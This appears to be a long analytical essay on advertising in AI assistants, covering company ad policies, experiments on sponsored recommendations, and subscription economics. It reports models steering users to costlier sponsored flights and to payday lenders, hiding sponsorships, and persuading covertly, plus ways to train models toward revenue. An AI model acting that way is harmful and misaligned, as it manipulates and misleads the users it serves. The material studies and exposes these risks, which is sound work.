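Google has moved furthest with ads around AI answers, but inside its search engine. It brought them to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and to 11 more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Ads can appear above or below the summary and, in some countries, within it. They come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns and go through Google's existing auction. SE Ranking found ads on 29% of commercial prompts in Google's AI Mode, slightly more than in ChatGPT. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports which holiday shopping categories attract the most ads.

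The Gemini app, a separate product, carried no ads in the spring of 2026, though Search Engine Land reported that Google had not ruled them out. Google can wait to add them because its search revenue lets it run a free assistant that doesn't pay for itself, which OpenAI can't do.

Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answers and chooses them based on the whole conversation in a session. A passage Microsoft calls an "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to the conversation. The label and position separate the ad from the answer, but an explanation of why a product suits the user is closer to a recommendation than an ordinary banner is.

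Meta, by contrast, says it may use what people tell Meta AI to choose the ads they see on its other services. If the nurse mentions to Meta AI that her feet hurt after long shifts, she may see ads for shoes on Instagram. In the formula for advertising income, her chat raises the price per ad in the feed, so Meta has no immediate need to sell space in the chat. As of May 2026, its public documents did not mention paid placement within the assistant's answers, although the assistant can help people find products. Using chats to choose ads elsewhere gives Meta a reason to encourage people to confide in the assistant, but less reason to make any particular answer favour a seller.

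Perplexity, an AI search company, began showing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 and later withdrew its ads out of concern for users' trust. It still lets Americans buy products within the service, but according to its help page, advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.

Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, xAI's assistant. This would put paid placements within the assistant's answers, which OpenAI has promised to avoid. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid advertising in Grok by May 2026, so the remark is evidence only that Musk was willing to consider it.

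Amazon already sold ads in its shopping results when it began testing them in Rufus, its shopping assistant, in 2024. The following year, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said he saw a role for advertising in Alexa+, its general assistant. Amazon earns money from both the ad and the purchase, so it has two reasons to care which product a shopper picks.

### Anthropic's pledge

In February 2026, a few days before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. It pledged that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses, and that Claude would not include product placements users had not asked for. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users* (2026) reports that Anthropic also attacked OpenAI's plan in a Super Bowl advert.

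Anthropic argued that ads would be out of place in an assistant because people bring it personal and difficult matters. It also thought that ads would give the company a reason to keep people talking, even if they never influenced the assistant's answers. Someone who asks for help with poor sleep, for instance, should not have to wonder whether the assistant is trying to sell her something. This position is stronger than OpenAI's because it removes the incentive instead of promising to resist it.

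Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign was less fair, because it showed AI advisers interrupting personal advice to pitch products, which OpenAI had promised ChatGPT would not do. Altman called the campaign dishonest and said Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people. He had a point about access, since OpenAI offers its free version to more than a billion people a week and needs some way to pay for it.

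Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, and the pledge currently costs it little. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the June quarter, against $6.7 billion for OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. At the $2 billion annual rate, OpenAI's ads bring in about $1.70 a year for each weekly user. If Claude had 100 million weekly users and earned the same from each, ads would add $170 million a year, less than 0.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its June-quarter rate.

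Anthropic gives up little revenue by keeping ads out of its assistant, so it has not shown what it would do if the sum were large. It is not obliged to keep its pledge, and has said only that it would be open about its reasons if it had to revisit the policy. Several platforms excluded ads when they were new and introduced them once they had matured. However, Anthropic's business customers would probably object to an assistant that also served advertisers, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to keep ads out that Facebook never had.

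### How OpenAI's position has shifted

Since 2024, most changes outside Perplexity have been towards more advertising, and OpenAI has moved furthest from its original position. It no longer treats advertising as a last resort, and it has loosened its rule on sensitive subjects. In February OpenAI said that ads could not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. By the autumn its engineers were training models to distinguish between conversations about a user's own mental health, where ads remain forbidden, and conversations about mental illness in general, where ads may be acceptable. SE Ranking found ads on 29% of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with under 3% in Google's AI Mode. Many of those prompts may have been about products rather than illness, but the February rule covered health as a whole.

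The ads have also changed form. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. Some advertisers can now sponsor a "Business Agent", a chatbot that answers questions about the seller's products, and in November OpenAI extended these agents to businesses outside the United States, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*. The user chooses whether to talk to the agent, so this doesn't break the promise about ChatGPT's own answers, but the app now offers her an assistant meant to sell to her alongside the one meant to serve her.

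OpenAI's February post had said that the company would expand into more subjects as its safeguards improved and would add new formats and ways for businesses to reach users. Battelle (2026), who has written about search advertising for decades, commented in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* that this left OpenAI a great deal of room. He thought the modest first ads resembled Google's 25 years earlier and expected far more sophisticated ones to follow. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has kept its promises to label ads and to keep chats from advertisers, and there is no public evidence that it has let advertisers alter answers.

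OpenAI says ads fund access for people who can't pay. Samantha Jacobson, who runs its advertising partnerships, said in October that the company would protect users' trust even at the expense of revenue, as quoted in Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*. The Daily Upside reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, down from an earlier figure of about $1.4 trillion, and that it forecasts annual revenue of $280 billion by then.

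Critics think advertising income will change OpenAI. *Advertising Will Change AI*, by the commentator dfewer, describes the advertiser as a second customer, and the one with the real money. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as its ad test began, expected the first ads to follow the company's principles. But she worried about later ones, because OpenAI was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override its own rules.

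An internal OpenAI memo somewhat supports her concern. According to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would replace user numbers as the company's most important measure, and that they should assess every project's effect on revenue before starting it. He wanted them to prioritize work that would raise revenue soon, ahead of a stock market listing planned for 2027. A team that must forecast the revenue from each change is in much the same position as Google's search team in 2019, although the memo doesn't tell anyone to change ChatGPT's answers, and subscriptions also count as revenue.

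The pressure is likely to grow. Digiday mentions a target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue. If that is for 2026, OpenAI will miss it, because even a steady annual rate of $1 billion from February to August and $3 billion from September to December would produce only about $1.6 billion. OpenAI also earns far less per person than established platforms do. Meta's annual revenue is about $71 per daily user, more than 40 times ChatGPT's ad revenue per weekly user. Some of that difference reflects how often people use the services, but OpenAI could still try to earn much of the rest.

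## Whether an assistant with advertisers still recommends what is best for the user

OpenAI could earn more from each user by showing more ads beside ChatGPT's answers. Any operator could also earn more by letting advertisers pay to influence the answers, which OpenAI has promised not to do. Researchers have tested how readily models favor advertisers in their answers and whether people notice.

### How payment can reach an answer

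The simplest way for an operator to steer an assistant's recommendations toward advertisers is through its standing instructions. A booking site can tell its assistant to favour certain airlines, and the model receives this instruction before every conversation. The operator can add or remove the instruction in minutes, and users normally don't see it.

Training a model to favour advertisers takes longer than instructing it to, and leaves less evidence. An operator could reward a model for answers that lead to clicks or sales, much as OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for a thumbs-up. Suppose one answer about work shoes gets an average rating of 4.0 and earns 1 cent, while another gets 3.9 and earns 6 cents. If the reward counts each cent as 0.03 rating points, the second answer scores higher, 4.08 to 4.03. The model would learn to favour the seller without anyone writing an instruction. *LLMAdBench*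 (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct proposal, an auction in which each advertiser has its own language model and bids for influence over the answer as it is generated, a word or part of a word at a time.

Paid content can also reach an assistant through the outside tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* looked for advertising on about 101,000 open servers that supply tools to assistants and found evidence of it on 579. This is a lower bound, because many other servers require a login. Only 9.3% of the ads it collected carried an explicit label, and 65% of their links hid their destination. An assistant could therefore pass on a paid recommendation without any sign that it was paid for. The paper proposes attaching a standard label to each paid item, which the user's app could display regardless of what the model writes.

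Finally, an operator can add advertising after the model has written its answer. Some systems rewrite the finished answer to work a product into it. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's new system for Copilot, which leaves the answer alone and chooses three ads to go with it. One model first decides whether the conversation suits an ad at all. In training, it gains a point for a right decision, loses one for missing a good opportunity and loses two for showing an ad where it shouldn't. It therefore scores best by showing an ad only when the chance that one is suitable exceeds 60%. If someone asks which shade of concealer suits her, the right decision is to show no ad, because the assistant can answer the question and she hasn't asked where to buy any.

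In a 20-day test, the system raised Microsoft's revenue per thousand, a standard advertising measure, by 22% and its ad coverage by 74%. Neither figure measures whether users were better off. Choosing ads after the answer is written keeps them from affecting that answer, but later answers could still be affected if an operator began using ad revenue to train its model.

### A flight at twice the price

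In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the first route on 23 models from seven families. Each model played the assistant on a booking site. Its instructions listed a few partner airlines that paid the site a commission, and encouraged but did not require the model to favour them. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and picked the sponsors at random so that a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

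Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

The operator's instruction left the models room to decline, and models given the same instruction behaved very differently, so obedience to the operator does not fully explain what they did. How well a user is protected from a booking site therefore depends partly on how another company trained the model the site uses. Larger models treated users better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

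The models recommended the expensive flight to well-off users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49% of the time. The audit of ChatGPT's ads found the opposite pattern, with poorer accounts seeing more advertising. The results don't conflict, because the audit counted ads beside the answers, whereas here the models could infer from the user's job or circumstances how much the extra cost would hurt.

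In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. On average, 65% of the time that models brought up the sponsored flight, they misled by omission by failing to disclose the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

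The worst results came from a test with payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. A user described serious money troubles to a model that had been told to promote such lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", so the model had a good reason not to mention them. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never mentioned them, but the other nine models in this test recommended them more than 60% of the time.

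Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to act only for the customer, and more often when told to act only for the company. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still chose it, often more than 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer. So an operator that wants its assistant to be loyal to users can't assume that instructing it to be will be enough.

### What a second team confirmed

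*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer users. The payday lender results were even worse than in the original study. The OpenAI models promoted the lenders in 200 of 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search that doesn't distinguish recommendations from warnings, but a check of 30 answers suggested that this made little difference.

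The second team also varied the commission and the user's wealth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed the model's recommendations, so it was not maximising the site's income. When the user's wealth rose from $500 to $200,000, the share of recommendations that were sponsored rose from about 12% to 90%. The model followed the instruction to favour sponsors mostly when the user could afford the sponsored option.

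However, the reproduction leaves the exact rates much less certain. Only three of its twelve models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The result also depended heavily on which model graded the answers. For the same 1,000 answers from the open-weight models, the sponsored rate was 47% with one grader, 65% with another and 71% with a third. The team's first attempt gave a rate of only 4.7%, because the grading model reached its length limit while still reasoning and gave no verdict. The finding that many models often favour a sponsor looks solid, but the claim that most do so most of the time is weaker.

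The paper also makes a doubtful comparison between its figure of 0.81 for GPT-3.5's underlying tendency to favour sponsors and the figure of 0.86 in the original. The 0.81 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to a probability of about 69%, while the 0.86 appears to be a probability already.

The second team then tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a short request:

| What the user adds | Sponsored rate, ten open-weight models | Sponsored rate, two OpenAI models |
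|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request worked best, but the table was probably only part of the reason, since asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table did nearly as well. Such a rule is easy to give when price is what matters, but the nurse who wants comfortable work shoes can't so easily reduce her wishes to a single number. The test also gave the model both flights. An assistant that searched only its partners' flights could present them neutrally in a table even if they were all bad options.

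### Choosing a book

These tests measured what models recommend, while *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

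Afterwards, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score below is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
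| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference to what people chose, even in a conversation. Telling the assistant to persuade people moved about 41 choices in every 100, measured against the 20% expected by chance. The five models did not differ significantly.

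The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. One likely reason for the small effect is that a label identifies a sponsored book but doesn't reveal how the assistant is treating the others. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. An assistant might truthfully call a sponsored thriller perfect for someone who loves clever detectives, and say of an unsponsored one only that some readers find it slow. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, the experiment can't establish that these tactics caused the success.

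It is less clear that people were worse off. Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the three persuasion versions, so most who had preferred the book to the dollar still did.

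But the sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest, because the software chose them at random. The experiment shows how much an assistant can influence people's choices, but not how much this harms them when the seller's product is more expensive or less suitable. People might also be harder to influence when buying a laptop with their own money than when choosing a free book.

### Ads within an ordinary answer

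Advertising could also make answers worse in ways unrelated to the product. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked relevant products into its replies, and ran it on standard tests with and without the advertising instructions. With the instructions, its score fell from 30.8% to 28.2% on a coding test and from 64.6% to 62.2% on a general knowledge test. Scores on four other tests barely changed. But when another model graded whole conversations, the version with ads scored lower in every category.

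The people who used the chatbot did not share this low opinion. Tang and colleagues gave each of 179 participants a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants rated the version with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. Those who saw labelled ads found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, although about half said they had not noticed the "Sponsored" link. Each version had only about 60 users, and the chatbot advertised whenever it could, so the exact ratings matter less than the pattern. An operator that looked only at users' ratings would decide to leave the ads unlabelled.

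*LLMAdBench* supports the same conclusion about where to put an ad. Ai and colleagues took 258 conversations and placed the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They showed people two versions at a time, with and without labels, and collected 18,576 judgments. From these they calculated a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 means no particular preference.

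| Position | Overall preference, unlabelled | Overall preference, labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

People liked an unlabelled ad best late in the answer, where it reads most like part of the advice, but preferred a labelled ad after the answer. They also said they would be most likely to click a labelled ad there, so labelling removed the conflict between the reader's preferred position and the advertiser's. However, people were judging how the answers read, so the results don't show whether they would buy something they later regretted.

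Companies can't safely replace these human judges with AI. The eight leading models that Ai and colleagues tested gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of comparisons when the order of the two versions was reversed. Seven of the eight preferred the ad after the answer whether or not the ad was labelled, so their verdicts didn't reflect the effect that labelling had on people.

### What users lose and the operator earns

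The flight experiment allows a rough estimate of the money at stake. For a given number of purchases:

users' loss = purchases × share steered × price difference

operator's gain = purchases × share steered × sponsored price × commission rate

Suppose 100,000 people book through an assistant that recommends the sponsored flight 47% of the time, as the open-weight models did. If half of those who get this recommendation follow it, 23,500 people buy the sponsored ticket. At the midpoints of the test's price ranges, each pays $1,350 instead of $600, so together they spend about $17.6 million more.

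| Commission | Operator's gain | Users' loss for each dollar gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.3 million | $56 |
| 10% | $3.2 million | $5.60 |
| 20% | $6.3 million | $2.80 |

At a 10% commission, each steered traveller loses $750 so that the operator can earn $135. The airlines receive the rest. In principle, the traveller could make Christiano's bargain and pay the operator, say, $200 not to steer her, but she would first have to know about the steering.

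The nurse's shoes involve less money and a smaller gap. If she buys the $110 pair instead of the $90 pair, she loses $20 and some comfort, while the operator earns $11. Over 23,500 such purchases, users lose $470,000 and the operator gains $258,500. When the price difference is modest, the operator gains more for each dollar users lose, and users are less likely to notice the difference.

In the book experiment, 14.6% of people whose assistant was hiding its purpose reported some bias, which suggests how often users would notice steering. If each of them left and was worth $200 a year, as in the earlier hotel example, steering would cost the operator about $29 per person. This is more than the $11 from the shoes but much less than the $135 from the flight. A concern for trust could therefore prevent many small cases of steering and still permit the most expensive ones. Real users might notice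 bias less often, since nobody asks them about it after each purchase, but they could easily discover that a fare was twice the usual price by checking elsewhere.

### How outsiders could detect steering

In all these experiments, the researchers steered the assistant with instructions alone. The results show that an operator could make an assistant favour sellers, often with one sentence. They don't show that any company does this in a deployed product, and the audit of ChatGPT's early ads did not test for it. The experiments also provide little evidence about how a model would behave if it were trained to increase revenue.

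One way to test whether advertising changes an assistant's recommendations is to record how often it recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising, and compare the change with that for similar brands that don't advertise. This would be a better test than putting the same questions to accounts with and without ads, because free and paid accounts may use different models, which could recommend different products for reasons unrelated to advertising.

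If an assistant normally recommends a brand in 20% of relevant conversations, such a test needs about 1,100 conversations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, and about 26,000 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 21%. Researchers would also have to cover many brands that started advertising at different times, because a company often begins a campaign when it has a new product, which might earn more recommendations on merit.

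Counting recommendations would miss an assistant that mentions every brand but undersells some of them. Salvi's team found that the length of descriptions can be a sign of this. When they told the assistant to persuade, it described sponsored books in 67 more words, on average, than other books. The difference was 29 words when the assistant was hiding its purpose, and almost zero when the software merely put sponsored books first. Auditors could compare the length of descriptions and the number of caveats for advertisers and their rivals, even where users notice nothing wrong.

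Comparisons between brands can't detect a change that helps all advertisers equally, such as an assistant steering more conversations towards shopping. To detect such a change, researchers would need records of ordinary conversations from before and after the operator introduced ads, and would have to separate the effect of advertising from the effects of other model updates over the same period.

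Auditors would have more direct evidence if they could see the operator's instructions, training rewards and experiment results. An instruction to favour a seller would be easy to recognise. A reward for revenue would show that the operator's training encouraged the model to favour sellers, but auditors would still have to test the model's answers to find out whether it had learned to.

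## Whether users will pay for a service that puts them first, or leave one that does not

If an audit found that an assistant was steering users towards advertisers, the operator would lose money only if those users then left or paid for something better. Christiano's bargain assumes that users will pay for a service that puts them first, and Altman's argument about trust assumes that they will leave one that doesn't. Most of the recent evidence on both assumptions comes from ChatGPT.

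### The subscribers advertisers want most

If Wiblin is right that the people most willing to pay are often those advertisers value most, a company that sets its fee by looking at the average user can lose money on its subscribers overall. Suppose it has three users:

| User | Advertising income a year | Most she would pay for the better service |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | $100 | $110 |
| Nurse | $40 | $60 |
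| Student | $10 | $5 |

The average user brings in $50 of advertising, so a fee of $55 looks profitable. But the student won't pay it, and the two who do are worth $70 each to advertisers:

| Annual fee | Who subscribes | Fees | Lost advertising | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | Surgeon and nurse | $110 | $140 | −$30 |
| $60 | Surgeon and nurse | $120 | $140 | −$20 |
| $70 | Surgeon | $70 | $100 | −$30 |
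| $110 | Surgeon | $110 | $100 | $10 |

The company does best by charging $110 and selling only to the surgeon. The nurse keeps the old service, although she values the new one at $20 more than it would cost the company to give it to her. Charging everyone a fee low enough for her to accept would earn the company less, because the surgeon would pay the lower fee too.

Charging different prices in different countries solves part of the problem. The Decoder reports that Pinterest earns $7.64 from the average American user and 21 cents from the average user elsewhere. OpenAI already charges less for its Go plan in India than in the United States. But a company can't easily charge the surgeon and the nurse different fees if they live in the same country.

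The problem could also be smaller than the example suggests, because people who would pay to avoid advertisements may never click on them. If advertisers paid by the click and the surgeon brought in only $5 in advertising revenue, the company could charge $60 and gain $75. Most ChatGPT campaigns are now billed by clicks or results, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail* (2026).

OpenAI currently loses little advertising revenue when a user subscribes. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, and even if she were worth 20 times the average of $1.70 to advertisers, OpenAI would give up only $34. Meta earns so much more advertising revenue per user that it would have to charge a high fee just to break even. The selection problem is therefore another reason why an incumbent finds it harder than a newcomer to change how it earns money.

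### A menu of plans

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a single company that sells several versions of an AI assistant. For each plan it chooses the quality of the answers, the amount of advertising and the price. Users differ only in how much they value quality, which the company can't observe:

benefit to the user = θ × quality × (1 − δ × ads) − price

Here *θ* is how much a user values quality, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across users, and *ads* is the amount of advertising, from 0 for none to 1 for a full load. *δ* is the share of the assistant's usefulness that a full load destroys, for example because the user trusts the answers less or tells the assistant less about herself. Better answers cost more to produce, but they let the company match advertisements more closely to the user's needs, which makes the advertisements more valuable.

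If the company can't show advertisements, it offers nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. It could make a cheap plan for them, but some people on the expensive plans would switch to it unless the company cut those prices as well. Advertising income can make the cheap plan worthwhile anyway. With one set of values that Ji and colleagues use, in which a full load of advertisements destroys 60% of the assistant's usefulness, their formulas divide users as follows:

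| Users, from least to most keen on quality | What advertising changes | Result for them |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | They still get nothing useful | No change |
| Next 42% | They get a more capable assistant with a full load of ads, for a small fee | Better off |
| Next 18% | They get a less capable assistant with some ads | Worse off |
| Top 15% | They get the same ad-free assistant at a higher price | Worse off |

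In this model, the user who values the service most pays about 5% more than she would if the company sold only subscriptions, even though she never sees an advertisement. The plans just below hers are worse than they would be otherwise, so she is less likely to downgrade and the company can charge her more. Advertising does widen access in the model, as OpenAI claims, but subscribers pay part of the cost.

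Ji and colleagues also study a cap on the amount of advertising. In an example where a full load of advertisements destroys 90% of the assistant's usefulness, users' total benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a complete ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the full load. The cap does best because it makes the cheap plans more useful while leaving enough income to pay for them. A much tighter cap does worse than a ban. With the milder values used for the table above, even a slight cap would reduce users' total benefit, because some people would lose the assistant altogether. In this model, then, a moderate cap helps users only where advertisements greatly reduce the assistant's usefulness, and the company would not choose to adopt one because it can't raise profit.

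In the model, everyone benefits when computing costs fall. The company improves the assistant, shows fewer advertisements and gives more people the ad-free version. It may still earn more from advertisers because the remaining advertisements appear beside better answers.

Two of the model's simplifications matter here. It assumes that advertisers pay the same for any two users on the same plan, so the company loses no more money when the surgeon leaves than when the student does. The main version also has only one company, so an unhappy user can stop using AI assistants but can't switch to a rival.

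### When to leave out an advertisement

Rivals do appear in the model of Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*. Each time a free user asks a question, the company decides whether to put an advertisement in the response, and she decides whether to use the response or go elsewhere. Good experiences without advertisements build up until she subscribes, while repeated advertisements make her more likely to leave for good. The company should show one only when:

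income from the ad now > future income the company expects to gain by leaving it out

For example, an advertisement might earn 6 cents and a new subscriber might be worth $200. If an ad-free answer raises the nurse's chance of subscribing by one in 2,000, the answer is worth 10 cents, and the company should leave the advertisement out. If an ad-free answer raises the student's chance by only one in 20,000, it is worth 1 cent, and the company should show her the advertisement.

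The rule protects people who might pay, so it would produce the pattern in the audit of ChatGPT, where accounts representing poorer people saw more advertisements, although there is no evidence that OpenAI uses such a rule. In the model, the company also has a reason to annoy people, because seeing more advertisements lowers the amount of good experience a user needs before she subscribes.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, stronger rivals push the company towards ad-free answers because fewer people put up with advertisements when they can go elsewhere. This result depends on an extra assumption about how competition affects the long-term value of ad-free answers, so the model does not show that competition must have this effect. A rival full of advertisements would also be a weaker threat than an ad-free one.

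In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, always showing advertisements brought in more money early but left the company with fewer users and subscribers. Never showing them kept the most users and won the most subscribers, but gave up the most early income. The most profitable policy was between these two, and a company that started with heavy advertising couldn't fully recover by switching later. But the simulated users leave because the model assumes that advertisements drive people away, so we need other evidence to tell whether real users leave, and how many.

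### How many people pay

In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Together they made up about 6.6% of its 900 million weekly users. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that by December more than 100 million people were paying, out of more than 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 8.3%. In October 2025, before this growth, analysts at Deutsche Bank had looked at transactions in five European countries and thought OpenAI might be struggling to find new subscribers (Fortune, 2025).

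Many of these people are not paying for an assistant without advertisements. OpenAI's total includes an unstated number of Go subscribers, who still see them. Early in the year, the company expected Go to help raise its consumer subscribers to 122 million by the end of 2026, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. It has probably fallen short, since the 100 million includes business users. Plus subscribers see no advertisements, but they can also use "dots", agents that watch their email and calendar and do tasks for them on the web. The figures show that tens of millions of people will pay for a more capable assistant, but they don't measure how much any of these people would pay for one that puts them first.

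Older services have the same difficulty. In March 2025 YouTube counted 125 million subscribers to its Premium and Music plans, including free trials, or roughly one in twenty of its users. Premium removes most advertisements and adds downloads and background play, but the recommendations still come from YouTube's usual system. Meta began selling ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in Europe in November 2023, under pressure from regulators, at about €10 a month on the web. A year later it cut the price to about €6, and only a very small share of users appear to have subscribed. Subscribers get the ordinary feed without advertisements, as Wiblin had predicted. The low take-up is unsurprising, because the typical user in the Facebook experiment valued removing advertisements at about 90 cents a month.

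Search is a closer test, because some companies have built search engines only for paying users. Kagi, which charges most members $5 or $10 a month and carries no advertising, had roughly 50,000 members in mid-2025, while Google has billions of users. Neeva, founded by two former Google executives, closed its ad-free search engine in 2023. Its founders said that persuading people to pay had been easier than persuading them to try a new search engine. If they were right, Neeva's failure is better evidence of Google's advantage as the default than of what people would pay for better search.

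The writer Matthew Yglesias argues in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that feeds are free because people subscribe only to things they are proud of, while Facebook and Instagram work best as temptations that people don't speak well of on reflection. Paying does give people a chance to reconsider, which scrolling does not. On this view, someone who would never subscribe to watch strangers quarrel might subscribe to ten minutes of her sister's clips. His rule has many exceptions, since people also pay for cigarettes and lottery tickets. But it suggests that low demand for paid versions of today's feeds is weak evidence about demand for a different kind of feed.

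### Whether ChatGPT's users left

Digiday's *As ChatGPT’s growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* quotes Reddit users who promised, before OpenAI introduced advertisements, to switch to Gemini or Claude as soon as they saw one. One analyst thought casual users in particular could move to a rival with almost no effort.

In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, a poll of 409 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, 83% said they would keep using free AI assistants with advertisements, and 6% planned to switch to a paid plan. The other 11% might leave or didn't know. Forrester ran the poll from 6 to 9 February, as the test of ads in ChatGPT began, and did not weight it to represent the public.

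Users' complaints are a poor guide to what they will do. Digiday reports a small survey in which 71% of 117 ChatGPT users were unhappy that OpenAI could train its models on their conversations. Only 40% of the unhappy users immediately turned off the setting that allowed this, although doing so was free.

ChatGPT's use has grown since the advertisements arrived, from about 900 million weekly users in February to more than 1.2 billion by the autumn. The number of paying users rose by about 41 million between February and December, equal to about 5% of February's free users. This is close to the 6% in Forrester's poll, but that may be a coincidence, since many of the new subscribers may have come for Go or for features such as dots. In March, OpenAI (2026) said that users rarely dismissed the advertisements, but it gave no figures.

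These totals rule out a mass departure of users but not a smaller loss. ChatGPT could have lost 100 million users because of advertisements and still grown by 300 million if 400 million others had joined. Measuring the loss would take a holdout experiment, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

Many users have also seen few advertisements so far. In the United States, 43% of the people eligible to see them do, and in Mexico 28% do. But advertisements are quickly becoming more common on some topics. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026) reports that among a panel of American computer users, the share of video game conversations with an advertisement rose from 3% to 47% between March and June. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra advertisements, and by December ChatGPT had shown advertisements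 for only ten months.

People can also stay and use the assistant more cautiously. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. If the nurse stops mentioning her health or her finances, she still counts as a weekly ChatGPT user, but its advice becomes less useful to her.

### Why people may not pay for what they value

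Habit keeps people with a service even when leaving is easy. By September 2026 many consumers had settled into a routine with one chatbot, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026). They may be satisfied, but a routine can also keep people from trying a rival they would prefer, as Neeva found.

Free assistants limit what users will pay for one that puts them first. If a loyal assistant is worth $600 a year to a user and a free one with advertisements is worth $570, the user will pay at most $30 a year for the loyal one, however much they depend on it. If they refuse to pay $50, that shows only that the loyal assistant is worth less than $50 more to them than the free one.

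A user may be unable to tell a loyal assistant from one falsely advertised as loyal. Suppose real loyalty is worth $150 a year to her and costs a company $100 in lost commissions. If she thinks half of the companies' claims are false, she will pay no more than $75, so the honest company can't cover its costs and withdraws. That leaves only companies making false claims, and once she realises this she will pay nothing. The economist George Akerlof described the same process in the market for used cars. Both the user and the honest company would have benefited from the sale, and a reliable audit might be enough to make it possible again.

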